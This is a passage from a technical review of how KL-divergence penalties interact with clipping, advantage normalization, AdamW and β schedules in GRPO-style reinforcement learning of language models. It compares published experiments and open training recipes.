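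When the penalty is instead part of the advantage, the clip multiplies both reward and penalty by the same c, so clipping removes both together. This is true even in the method of Yao and colleagues, which adds the penalty after normalization but before the clip. They consider the shared treatment a benefit because the ratio ρ then corrects the penalty, as well as the reward, for the use of old samples. But the penalty also has no effect on a token whose probability has just moved a long way, at least until the next batch resets ρ to 1.

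Merging can also change which clipping boundary applies. If future log-ratios add up to 60 nats, the penalty at β = 0.04 is 2.4, and the advantage of 2 becomes −0.4. The clip then limits how far the token's probability can fall below its old value, rather than how far it can rise.

### How many tokens this affects

If clipping removes the reward gradient from a fraction f of tokens, and those tokens are otherwise typical, the total reward gradient is multiplied by 1 − f. A KL penalty in the loss keeps its full gradient, so its effective coefficient over the whole update is β/(1 − f).

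Most published clipping fractions are small. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports averages above 11% and 15% for GSPO, the variant that clips whole responses, on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced GSPO, found that it clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. These figures suggest a fraction of about 0.1% for GRPO, though they come from different models and settings. A different token filter, in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), removed between 0.17% and 4.03% of tokens on average.

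| Share of tokens without reward gradient | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (GRPO, rough inference) | 1.001β |
| 4% (highest average for the token filter) | 1.04β |
| 11% (GSPO, 7 billion parameters) | 1.12β |
| 15% (GSPO, 14 billion parameters) | 1.18β |

The share of tokens clipped understates the effect of clipping, because clipped tokens tend to have larger gradients than most. A token whose old probability is above 1/1.2 = 0.83 can never reach the upper clipping limit. In one of the GRPO-style runs that Yang, Dou and colleagues examined, about 95% of tokens had a probability above 0.9 after some 60 steps, so upward clipping affects only the few uncertain tokens. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* shows that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability. For example, if 95% of tokens have a probability of 0.99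 and the other 5% have a probability of 0.5, clipping 0.15% of all tokens, all from the uncertain group, removes about 2% of the summed gradient size.

For ordinary GRPO, then, clipping probably strengthens a KL penalty in the loss by a few percent at most. This is a small effect compared with dividing advantages by σ, which at least halves the effective coefficient in large groups. Clipping would matter more if it affected a larger fraction of tokens. In the same example, clipping 4% of tokens would remove 58% of the reward gradient and more than double the effective coefficient.

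### Other ways of clipping

Some developers raise only the upper limit, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. Raising it to 1.28 increases the largest factor over 100 batches from 83 million to 53 billion. The change gives tokens that are becoming more likely a larger range in which to move, and k3 pulls only weakly on those above their reference probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also tests a wider lower limit, which lets rare tokens with negative advantages lose probability faster. As a token's probability falls, the model is less likely to sample it again and therefore less likely to receive k3's large correction for it.

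GSPO computes one ratio per response:

s = (π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|).

Zheng and colleagues clip s to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit corresponds to a total log-ratio of 0.4 nats, which makes the response about 1.5 times as likely as under the old policy. GRPO's limit of 1.2 on each token would allow 182 nats. GSPO therefore places a much tighter limit on whole responses within a batch, but this limit is also relative to the old policy, so 100 batches at the limit add up to 40 nats. When the clip takes effect, every token in the response loses its reward gradient at once, and only the KL loss, if the run has one, still acts on the response.

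CISPO caps the importance weight and keeps the gradient. At ρ = 3, with a cap of 1.2 and an advantage of 2, the reward still contributes 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, where GRPO's clip would leave zero. The effective coefficient on the token is β/1.2. The reference penalty therefore has to work against the reward on every token, including those where GRPO's clip would leave only the penalty. Qi and colleagues object that CISPO ignores the trust region, the zone around the old policy where updates are supposed to stay.

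### Clamps on the KL estimate

Some code clamps the KL estimate itself. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) describes how AlpacaFarm, an open-source framework for RLHF experiments, replaces each token's k1 value with max(0, log(π_θ/π_ref)). This clamp makes the penalty nonnegative and less noisy but biased.

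In the earlier two-token example, the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The clamp doesn't change the k1 value on A, but it changes the value on B from −1.099 to zero.

| | Average value | Gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.335 | 0.287 |
| k1 clamped at zero | 0.555 | 0.111 |

Clamping makes the logged KL 66% too high and the pull toward the reference 61% too weak. It removes the bonus for sampling B, the token the model underweights relative to the reference, and that bonus supplied most of the pull. Anyone who tunes β using the logged KL would conclude that the model is further from the reference than it is and that the penalty needs to be stronger.

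Applying the same clamp in the loss instead makes the gradient ∇log π_θ on tokens to which the model assigns more probability than the reference does, and zero on the rest. On average, this is the gradient of the total probability of those favored tokens, which is also the gradient of the total variation distance from the reference. Plain k1 has zero expected gradient as a loss, so the clamp turns an ineffective penalty into a working one, but it penalizes total variation distance instead of KL.

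An upper clamp does more damage in the loss, because the gradient is zero wherever the value is capped. Suppose the code caps each token's k3 value at 10. A token that has lost probability reaches the cap when its reference probability is about 13.6 times the model's. A token that has gained probability reaches it only when the model's probability is about 60,000 times the reference's. The cap therefore almost never affects tokens that have gained probability, but it removes the large corrections on tokens that have lost it. The earlier token with probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the model gets a pull of zero instead of −99. The same cap on k2 removes the gradient once a token is about 87 times more or less likely under the model than under the reference.

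Such caps keep a single token from dominating the update. At β = 0.04, a token with u = 10,000 would enter the update with a weight of about 400, while advantages are around 2. Capping the pull instead of the value would also prevent this, and it would preserve the pull's direction. With a cap of 10, the neglected token would still get a pull of −10. A cap on the value is less harmful in the reward, because the penalty stops growing but stays at its maximum.

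### AdamW and the scale of the reward

Most of this training uses AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. Leaving aside weight decay, the step is proportional to

m / (√v + δ),

where δ is a small constant. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the reward scale. Without a KL term, multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies m and √v by 10, and the factor cancels. The model follows the same path at either scale.

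The cancellation holds only if δ is negligible. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement-learning code uses 10⁻⁵. If a parameter's gradients are also around 10⁻⁵, the step is half its full size, and multiplying the rewards by 10 raises it to 91%.

When β is above zero, AdamW cancels only part of the effect of reward scale. As in the plain objective, multiplying rewards by 10 is equivalent to dividing β by 10 and multiplying the whole gradient by 10. AdamW cancels the increase in gradient size, but the KL penalty is still ten times weaker relative to the reward. Reward scale can therefore matter once a penalty is added, even if it made no difference in runs without one. This applies mainly to methods such as Dr. GRPO that don't divide by each group's standard deviation, since that division removes a common reward scale beforehand.

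The same cancellation can make β irrelevant. If every group in every batch is unanimous, the reward gradient disappears and only the penalty's gradient is left, with β as its common factor. Coefficients of 0.04 and 0.0004 would then eventually produce steps of the same size. How long this takes depends on how quickly the earlier reward gradients decay out of v. √v takes about 180 updates to shrink a hundredfold if v's decay factor is 0.95 per update, and about 9,200 if it is 0.999. This is a limiting case, since real batches nearly always include some mixed groups, but it shows that a small β does not guarantee a small step late in training.

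### Momentum past the clip boundary

Because m is a running average, AdamW keeps updating the weights after the gradient stops. Fontana and colleagues consider a model that has just reached the clip boundary and receives no further reward gradient. At each step, m is multiplied by 0.9 and √v by √0.95 ≈ 0.975, so the step size is multiplied by 0.9/0.975 ≈ 0.92. The first step after the boundary is 92% as large as the last unclipped step, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. The first three steps together cover 2.6 times the distance of the last unclipped step.

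A penalty in the loss is the only new gradient in this phase, but it has to overcome the momentum first. Suppose the reward gradient was steady at 1 and the penalty at −0.02. After k clipped steps,

m = 0.9ᵏ − 0.02,

which stays positive for 37 steps. By then most runs would have sampled new batches and reset the ratios many times. The penalty may be the only force on a clipped token, but it seldom has time to reverse the token's movement.

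Fontana and colleagues derive this overshoot but show no training runs, and they assume that the entire reward gradient vanishes at once. GRPO clips only a small fraction of tokens, so most tokens still contribute reward gradient. Because all tokens share the same parameters, those gradients can also push a clipped token's probability ratio further past the clip boundary, and momentum probably contributes less to the overshoot than they do.

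### Limiting the gradient norm

Training code commonly applies a second, unrelated kind of clipping, which multiplies the total gradient g by c/‖g‖ when its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c. This scales the reward and penalty terms by the same factor, so within one update it shortens the step without changing their ratio.

Across updates the ratio can change, because the factor differs from batch to batch. Take a limit of 1 and two batches in which the penalty directly opposes the reward:

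| | Reward gradient | Penalty gradient | Factor | Reward after limiting | Penalty after limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Batch 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 0.4 | | 1.85 | 0.25 |

Gradient clipping raises the penalty from 8% to 13.5% of the reward, as if β were 1.7 times larger. When the penalty itself causes the large gradients, for instance through a rare token with a huge k3 correction, clipping weakens the penalty relative to the reward. AdamW does not undo these shifts, because it cancels only a factor that is the same in every update, and clipping shrinks batches by different amounts before m averages over them.

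### Whether clipping can replace the penalty

*Learn from the Gap* states that many recent works have begun to omit the KL term "due to clipping". *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) justifies a GRPO setup without the penalty by stating that long reasoning can benefit from moving away from the initial model and that clipping is enough for stability.

One version of PPO subtracts β·KL(π_old‖π_θ), a penalty for leaving the old policy. Clipping can replace that penalty and needs less tuning, but it does not replace the reference penalty, which measures distance from a different model. As the compounding above shows, limiting one distance does not limit the other. In a run with one update per batch, the clip normally has no effect.

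Clipping alone does not always keep the policy close enough to the old one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch using clipped GRPO and a reward given only at the end of each episode. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the error rose during training. A KL penalty toward the policy that generated the batch, with β = 0.04, prevented this.

Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B using clipped PPO, with and without a KL penalty at β = 0.02. By step 180, the true KL from the reference model was about six times as high without the penalty as with the standard k1 estimator. Both runs used clipping, so clipping alone did not keep the model close to the reference. Removing the penalty did not hurt answer quality. After 100 steps, language-model judges preferred the unpenalized model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the model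 trained with the k1 penalty. Across all their runs, though, win rates fell once the KL went well above 0.12 nats per token. The researchers used low-rank adaptation to train only about 0.2% of the parameters, which probably also limited how far the model moved from the reference. They lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full training.

The effect of the KL loss on benchmark scores depends on the model. Yao and colleagues trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with and without a KL loss, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with the KL loss and 29.4% without it. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% with it and 53.1% without it. The larger model's result is a fair reason to leave the KL loss out of a similar run, but the smaller model's result is hard to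 reconcile with the claim that clipping had already made the KL loss unnecessary.

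## Controlled training experiments

Removing the KL penalty from a training run shows whether the penalty matters. A more demanding test keeps β fixed and changes only how the code applies the penalty, which should change the result if the derivations are right.

### Four placements at the same β

Shah and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition questions, rewarding correct final answers. They used either the k1 or k3 KL estimator, in either the reward or the loss, with β from 0.05 to 1. The reference was the starting model. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

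The advantages came from REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other four responses from each response's reward and does not divide by a standard deviation. Because a response is not part of its own baseline, the small factor G/(G−1) does not arise either, so normalization leaves β unchanged.

| Placement | Average gradient, from the derivations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
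| k1 in the reward | Correct for KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased, sometimes with the wrong sign | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The ranking matches the algebra. The k1 loss behaved like pure noise, in that accuracy was about the same as with no penalty where training stayed stable. Llama's training became unstable at every β except 0.1. Because the noise grows with β, chance probably played some part in the run failing at 0.05 but staying stable at 0.1. The paper's text describes the Qwen run at β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption describes it as unstable.

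The two stable placements differed in accuracy. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation task, with scores averaged over 32 attempts per question and three seeds. The relative gains were:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Qwen gained most on tasks outside mathematics, but Llama gained most on mathematics, so the results give little support to the idea that a correct gradient helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

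Shah and colleagues then tested the gradient explanation more directly by training Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. They did the same with k1. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. The best results came from k1 in the reward on mathematics and from k3 in both places on the science questions.

### Equal β or equal KL

In runs compared at the same β, k1 in the reward may score higher than k3 in the loss only because it restrains the model less. Raising β lowered accuracy with both stable placements, and the run with no penalty did best on a code-reasoning task with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

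Shah and colleagues found that KL(π_ref‖π_θ) stayed lower during training with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward. This is consistent with the k3 loss being the stronger restraint, but k3 in the loss minimizes that direction of the KL, so the value could be lower even if the two penalties were equally strong overall. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues conclude that neither measurement directly explains the gap in accuracy.

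Tang and Munos plotted reward against the measured KL(π_θ‖π_ref) of whole responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH training problems, with four samples per gradient estimate. At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and the k3 loss gave similar curves. With the k1 loss, the model reached the same reward at a higher KL, whatever the value of β. With the penalties that worked, a larger β let the model reach a given reward at a lower KL.

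The two studies are consistent if k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss follow the same curve but end up at different points on it with the same β. The advantage Shah and colleagues found would then come from weaker regularization, and tuning β separately for each placement would remove much of it. However, Tang and Munos plotted only training reward, so their curves don't rule out a difference on other subjects, where Qwen gained most.

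In a second experiment, Tang and Munos started with a large divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model by minimizing the KL, with no task reward. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily lowered KL(π_θ‖π_ref), while the k3 loss reduced it only a little. Adding the future terms lowered the KL faster, and reducing the noise in that full gradient improved the result further.

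This is good evidence that the omitted terms matter when two models are far apart. The poor result for k3 also fits the derivation, since most of the k3 loss's gradient comes from tokens that the trained model rarely samples. But the setting is extreme, because a normal run starts at the reference and its model has to drift a long way before the conditions are comparable. A normal run also has a reward that opposes the penalty throughout.

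### Older samples

Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time, so the responses come from a copy several updates old. Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison in this asynchronous setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens and β = 0.005. They tested asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples.

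Training without a penalty was unstable in these runs. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it, while the other two placements did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation task. The stabilizing β was a tenth of the smallest value used in the runs with fresh samples, where a penalty seemed only to reduce accuracy. A developer who removes the penalty after a test with fresh samples may therefore find that training becomes unstable when the same recipe moves to an asynchronous system.

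### Three sizes of Qwen3

Yao and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides by σ, to train Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems. They again sampled five responses per prompt, but allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. They compared no KL penalty, a penalty in the loss, a penalty in the reward, and their own correction, which applies the penalty after normalization.

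The runs with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three sizes. The other scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The first number is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the second is the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Run | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2 / 15.7 | 47.5 / 21.5 | 55.6 / 27.6 |
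| No penalty | 49.5 / 30.6 | 59.1 / 42.5 | 64.6 / 49.9 |
| Penalty in the loss | 50.9 / 30.6 | 68.3 / 48.7 | 61.8 / 45.7 |
| Correction after normalization | 52.2 / 30.7 | 66.6 / 46.5 | 72.6 / 53.6 |

No method performs best at every model size. The correction leads by a wide margin at 30 billion parameters, trails the ordinary loss term at 4 billion, and makes almost no difference to single-attempt results at 1.7 billion. Yao and colleagues' standard deviations come from resampling the 16 attempts, so they measure random variation in the evaluation but not between training runs. Chance in training could therefore explain some of the changes in ranking.

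The strength of the penalty could account for others. Yao and colleagues list β = 0.01 for their correction but give no β for the baselines. Even with the same β, the penalties would differ in strength. If 3,000 tokens remain in a response and their log-ratios average 0.001 nats, the correction subtracts 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 from the current token's advantage. A k2 loss with the same β would subtract 0.00001 for a token with that average log-ratio. In a single update, however, the log-ratios of later tokens mostly add noise.

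Realized KL would help here, and the training plots for the 30-billion-parameter model include a metric called "PPO-KL", which is lowest for the correction. Yao and colleagues describe it as drift from the reference policy but give no formula. In PPO code, that name usually refers to the divergence between the current model and the old policy. If their metric follows this convention, a low value means that the model changed little between sampling a batch and training on it, and the metric does not measure the total distance from the reference.

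### Why the penalty in the reward worked once and collapsed once

One study thus recommends putting the penalty in the reward, and the other reports that this destroys the model. The setups differed in several ways:

| | Shah and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the group's standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Estimator in the reward | k1 was stable, k3 collapsed | Not stated for the failed runs; the analysis assumes k1 |
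| β | 0.05 to 1 | Not stated for the failed runs |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Updates per batch of samples | One, with an extra test of four | Four |
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3 base models |

The normalization is the most likely cause. When every response in a group gets the same task reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels β and can turn tiny KL differences into advantages above 1. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so these advantages stay small. In the earlier group of four correct responses, RLOO's largest advantage would be about 0.005 at β = 0.04, compared with 1 for a single correct response among wrong ones.

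Unanimous groups are common on hard problems. When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 59% of groups of five are unanimous, and at 2%, 90% are. A weak base model would therefore receive many of these full-strength pushes starting in the first few updates.

The pushes could also reinforce themselves. Total log-ratios tend to grow with length, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one often has the highest normalized advantage. If the model then learns to answer briefly and solves fewer problems, more groups will be all wrong and the pressure toward short answers will increase. Yao and colleagues report only that the runs collapsed, so this explanation is a guess.

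The best evidence for the role of normalization comes from Yao and colleagues' comparison. Their corrected method uses the same kind of penalty, models, data, response lengths and number of updates as the failed one. The main difference is that it adds the penalty after the division. It also leaves out past log-ratios, but these affect only the noise. Training with the corrected method was stable at all three model sizes, so if the failed runs used a similar β, moving the penalty was enough to stabilize training.

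Two of the other differences, the number of updates per batch and response length, look less important. In an extra test by Shah and colleagues, training with k1 in the reward stayed stable with four updates per batch. Longer responses make a summed penalty larger, by up to a factor of eight here. But Shah and colleagues raised β by a factor of 20 without destabilizing training with k1 in the reward, so a large penalty does not by itself cause a collapse.

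The failed runs may have used k3, since their estimator is unstated, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. They would then be repeating the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw. Yao and colleagues also tested k3 in place of k1 in their correction on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 52.4% with k3 and 52.2% with k1, which weakens the explanation but does not rule it out. The code does not differentiate k3 in the correction, so k3 contributes the same half of the gradient there as it does in the reward. It did no visible harm after normalization, probably because β was only 0.01, a fifth of the smallest value that Shah and colleagues tried.

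A decisive experiment would put k1 in the reward and vary only whether advantages are divided by the group's reward standard deviation. Until someone runs it, the two studies are consistent with the rule that a KL penalty in the reward is safe with a leave-one-out baseline and risky with GRPO's group normalization.

### Switching normalization alone

Several papers do switch the division by σ on and off, though to study task performance. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) offers the cleanest demonstration that the division changes where training ends up. The task gives a bonus for diverse answers, so at the resting point two answers both keep some probability. The paper computes that point in advance and then trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model:

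| Responses per prompt | Predicted without the division | Predicted with it | Trained model, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The trained models were within 0.01 of the predictions. This confirms that σ affects more than the step size when the reward depends on the rest of the group, and that its effect depends on group size. The result supports the general method behind the derivations but doesn't test the βσ formula, which concerns a competing KL term.

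Results on ordinary tasks are mixed. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with division by the standard deviation and 29.3% without it. The share of correctly formatted answers was 76% with the division and zero without it, compared with almost 5% before training. Removing the division can therefore prevent a model from optimizing one of its rewards at all.

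*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found the opposite with a learned reward model. When several responses are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and dividing by the scores' small standard deviation amplifies it. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

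A developer who copies either result while keeping a KL loss would also change the effective coefficient. A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies normalization and β together and reports the realized KL. Such an experiment could test the derivations' prediction that, in groups of eight, a run that doesn't divide by the standard deviation should need a β about a third to a half as large to keep the same balance between reward and KL. If the two runs still ended at very different KLs after β was adjusted, the averaged formula would be missing something important, such as the way different prompts interact through shared parameters.

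### Changing β during training

The early controller from OpenAI adjusted β to reach a target KL. Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FG-ExPO*, adjust it according to accuracy instead. They argue that a model should be free to leave the reference while it is failing and should stay closer once it succeeds. Their coefficient is

β_batch = β·(tanh(a) + 1)/2,

where a is the share of correct responses in the batch. It rises from 0.5β when every response is wrong to 0.88β when every response is right.

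They combined this schedule with standard GRPO, a k3 loss, β = 0.02 and groups of eight, so the division by σ acts on the balance as well. Suppose every prompt in the batch has the same success rate. Multiplying the schedule by the averaged formula for groups of eight gives:

| Success rate | Effective coefficient, fixed β | Effective coefficient, adaptive β |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0086 | 0.0047 |
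| 50% | 0.0108 | 0.0079 |
| 90% | 0.0086 | 0.0074 |
| 99% | 0.0077 | 0.0067 |

The schedule loosens the penalty on hard batches, as intended. It raises the nominal coefficient as the model goes from 50% to 99%, but the penalty does not tighten as intended, because dividing by σ weakens it more than the schedule strengthens it.

Lin and colleagues tested the schedule on Qwen3-8B-Base, separately from a second change that samples more problems of medium difficulty. The scores are the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks:

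| Run | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with fixed β | 74.0 |
| Adaptive β only | 75.2 |
| New sampling only | 76.3 |
| Both | 76.7 |

The evidence for adaptive β is thin. The 1.1-point improvement comes entirely from one benchmark, the 2025 AIME, where the score rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three more of its 30 problems solved. Two other benchmarks didn't change and three got worse. Adding the adaptive β schedule to the new sampling method raised the average by only 0.4 points.

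The adaptive coefficient is below 0.02 at every accuracy, so the adaptive run always had a weaker penalty than the baseline. A control run with β fixed at about 0.015 would show whether the adjustment helps or whether the model just benefits from less regularization. Lin and colleagues note that a constant multiplier would amount to GRPO with a rescaled β, but they do not report such a run or the KL that any of their models reached.

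Their sampling change also affects regularization. It draws problems that the model always or never solves about 36% as often as problems it solves half the time. Those extreme problems produce most of the unanimous groups, where the reward contributes no gradient to oppose the KL loss. Sampling them less often therefore weakens the penalty relative to the reward over the whole dataset, even with β fixed, and this might explain part of the gain from the new sampling.

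Zhang and Ba leave β alone and move the reference. Their reference is a running average of the model's own parameters:

θ_avg ← η·θ_avg + (1 − η)·θ,

with η slightly below 1. They combined it with their partly exact KL estimator. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on olympiad problems, against 50.8% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. These headline comparisons change the reference and the estimator together, so they don't show how much the moving reference contributes.

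The moving reference changes what β controls. Zhang and Ba analyze a simplified case in which the reward gradient g and the curvature λ of the KL stay constant. With learning rate α, the gap between the model and its running average settles at

αg / (1 − η + αβλ).

With a fixed reference, η = 1 and the gap is g/(βλ), so the penalty eventually stops the model at a distance that depends on β. With η below 1, the reference follows the model, which keeps moving by (1 − η) times the gap at every step. For example, if αβλ = 0.01 and η = 0.99, the model moves half as fast as it would without a penalty, but it never stops. A larger β slows it further. In this simplified case, no finite β limits how far the model can eventually move from its starting point, and the logged KL from the running average would stay level throughout.

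## What open post-training reports and code disclose

Many developers of open models publish β along with some of the settings that change its effect. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 in early 2024, and an NVIDIA run in 2025 used 0.0001, 400 times smaller. Other developers have removed the KL penalty.

### The recipes

The following four reports describe training recipes that include a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and its supplement describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1, its first large reasoning models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, about 16,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) covers a later DeepSeek model. *Nautile-370M* (2026) covers a very small model.

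The models in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and in *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, were trained without a KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits the penalty and otherwise follows DAPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) does not list a KL penalty among the components of the Allen Institute for AI's current objective, although the institute used one in *Tulu 3*. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that call software tools, sets the KL coefficient β to zero.

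In the table, a dash means that a setting doesn't apply or that the description of the method leaves it open.

| Report | β | KL penalty | Divisor for advantages | Loss average | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | k3 in the loss | Group's σ | Per response | Symmetric |
| *Tulu 3* | 0.05 (8B), 0.07 (70B) | In the reward | Batch's σ | — | 0.2 each way |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | Group's σ | — | ε = 10 |
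| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0 | None | Group's σ | All tokens in the batch | Symmetric |
| *Magistral* | 0 | None | Minibatch's σ | All tokens in the group | Upper limit 0.26 to 0.28 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | k3 in the loss | Group's σ | — | 0.2 down, 0.4 up |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* (DAPO) | 0 | None | Group's σ | All tokens in the group | Separate limits |
| *Olmo 3* | — | None listed | None | All tokens in the batch | Raised upper limit |
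| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain | ρ·k3 in the loss | None | Per response | Symmetric, plus a mask |
| *Nautile-370M* | — | In the loss | None | All tokens in the group | — |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | k3 in the formula only | — | All tokens in the group | Symmetric |

Some of these reports also plot the realized KL. *Tulu 3* shows it for several values of β, *Scaling Up RL* for eight consecutive runs, and the Skywork report for runs with and without the penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also from the Allen Institute, plots KL alongside reward and response length for its 13-billion-parameter model. Without these curves, readers have to infer the strength of the penalty from its settings.

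### Effective coefficients in real runs

The KL coefficients in *Tulu 3* need correcting mainly for the scale of the reward. A correct answer earned 10 points, a value that the developers chose after pilot experiments and did not tune further. The final coefficients of 0.05 and 0.07 are therefore equivalent to 0.005 and 0.007 with a reward of 1. The code also divides advantages by their standard deviation, but this doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty because the advantages already include the penalty.

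The GRPO runs require more assumptions. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that every prompt has the same success rate, and that reward and penalty share one average. R1 also had a reward for correct formatting, so assume that every response earned it. With 16 responses per prompt, the averaged formula derived earlier gives:

| Run | Nominal β | Unanimous groups | Effective coefficient at 50% success | At 90% success |
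|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 0.05 | Not applicable | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Kept (assumed) | 0.00052 | 0.00035 |
| Skywork's test of the penalty | 0.001 | Discarded | 0.00052 | 0.00029 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Discarded | 0.000052 | 0.000029 |

These figures correct only for reward scale, normalization and discarded groups. Tulu's penalty also counts the later drift that each token leads to, which a k3 loss omits, so the true gap between the first row and the others depends on how far each model moved. *DeepSeekMath* is missing from the table because its rewards came from a learned reward model, and their standard deviation σ could have almost any value.

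*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives the factor σ differently, by expanding the divergence of the optimal policy from the starting model, KL(π_init‖π*), in powers of 1/β. The leading term is p(1−p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardized ones. These are equal when the raw-reward coefficient is βσ, where σ = √(p(1−p)) and β is the coefficient used with standardized rewards. The expansion is accurate only for large β. With standardized rewards, β = 0.001 and p = 0.5, the leading term is 500,000 nats, while the exact value is about 999. The gradient argument is therefore more reliable at the coefficients in the table.

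All of these coefficients are too small to limit accuracy at the optimum. Under the plain objective, even a coefficient of 0.005 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰. Small coefficients can still restrain drift that earns no reward. Raising a 40% success rate to 100% requires a KL divergence of only log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats per response, regardless of length. A real run may drift much further than that, and even a small β penalizes the excess.

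### A sweep of β with the penalty in the reward

*Tulu 3* contains the most informative test of β among these reports. The developers trained on grade-school math, competition math and instructions with checkable constraints, one task at a time, with β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. On grade-school math, they also tested values as low as 0.001, which is 0.0001 per unit of reward.

Lowering β raised the realized KL, as expected, but on the two math tasks a higher KL did not reliably bring a higher training reward. It usually came with a lower average score across all evaluations, including those of skills outside the training task. β was the main thing that varied within each set of runs, so this is better evidence that the penalty preserves other abilities than a correlation across unrelated models would be. In the one exception to this pattern, the developers added a reward model's scores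 to the checker's reward, and the run with the largest KL had the highest average.

With the same β, training from a weaker supervised model reached the same training reward as training from a preference-tuned one, but at a larger KL. A difference in this direction is expected under the plain objective, because the KL needed for near-perfect accuracy is log(1/p_ref), where p_ref is the reference model's success rate. This KL is 0.22 nats if the reference succeeds 80% of the time and 0.69 nats if it succeeds half the time. Copying β from a recipe with a stronger starting model therefore won't reproduce that recipe's KL.

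In a separate comparison with a learned reward model, the average score was 54.5 at β = 0.0325 and 55.5 at β = 0.05. The starting checkpoint had scored 55.7, so the stronger KL penalty may have helped mainly by limiting how much training lowered the score.

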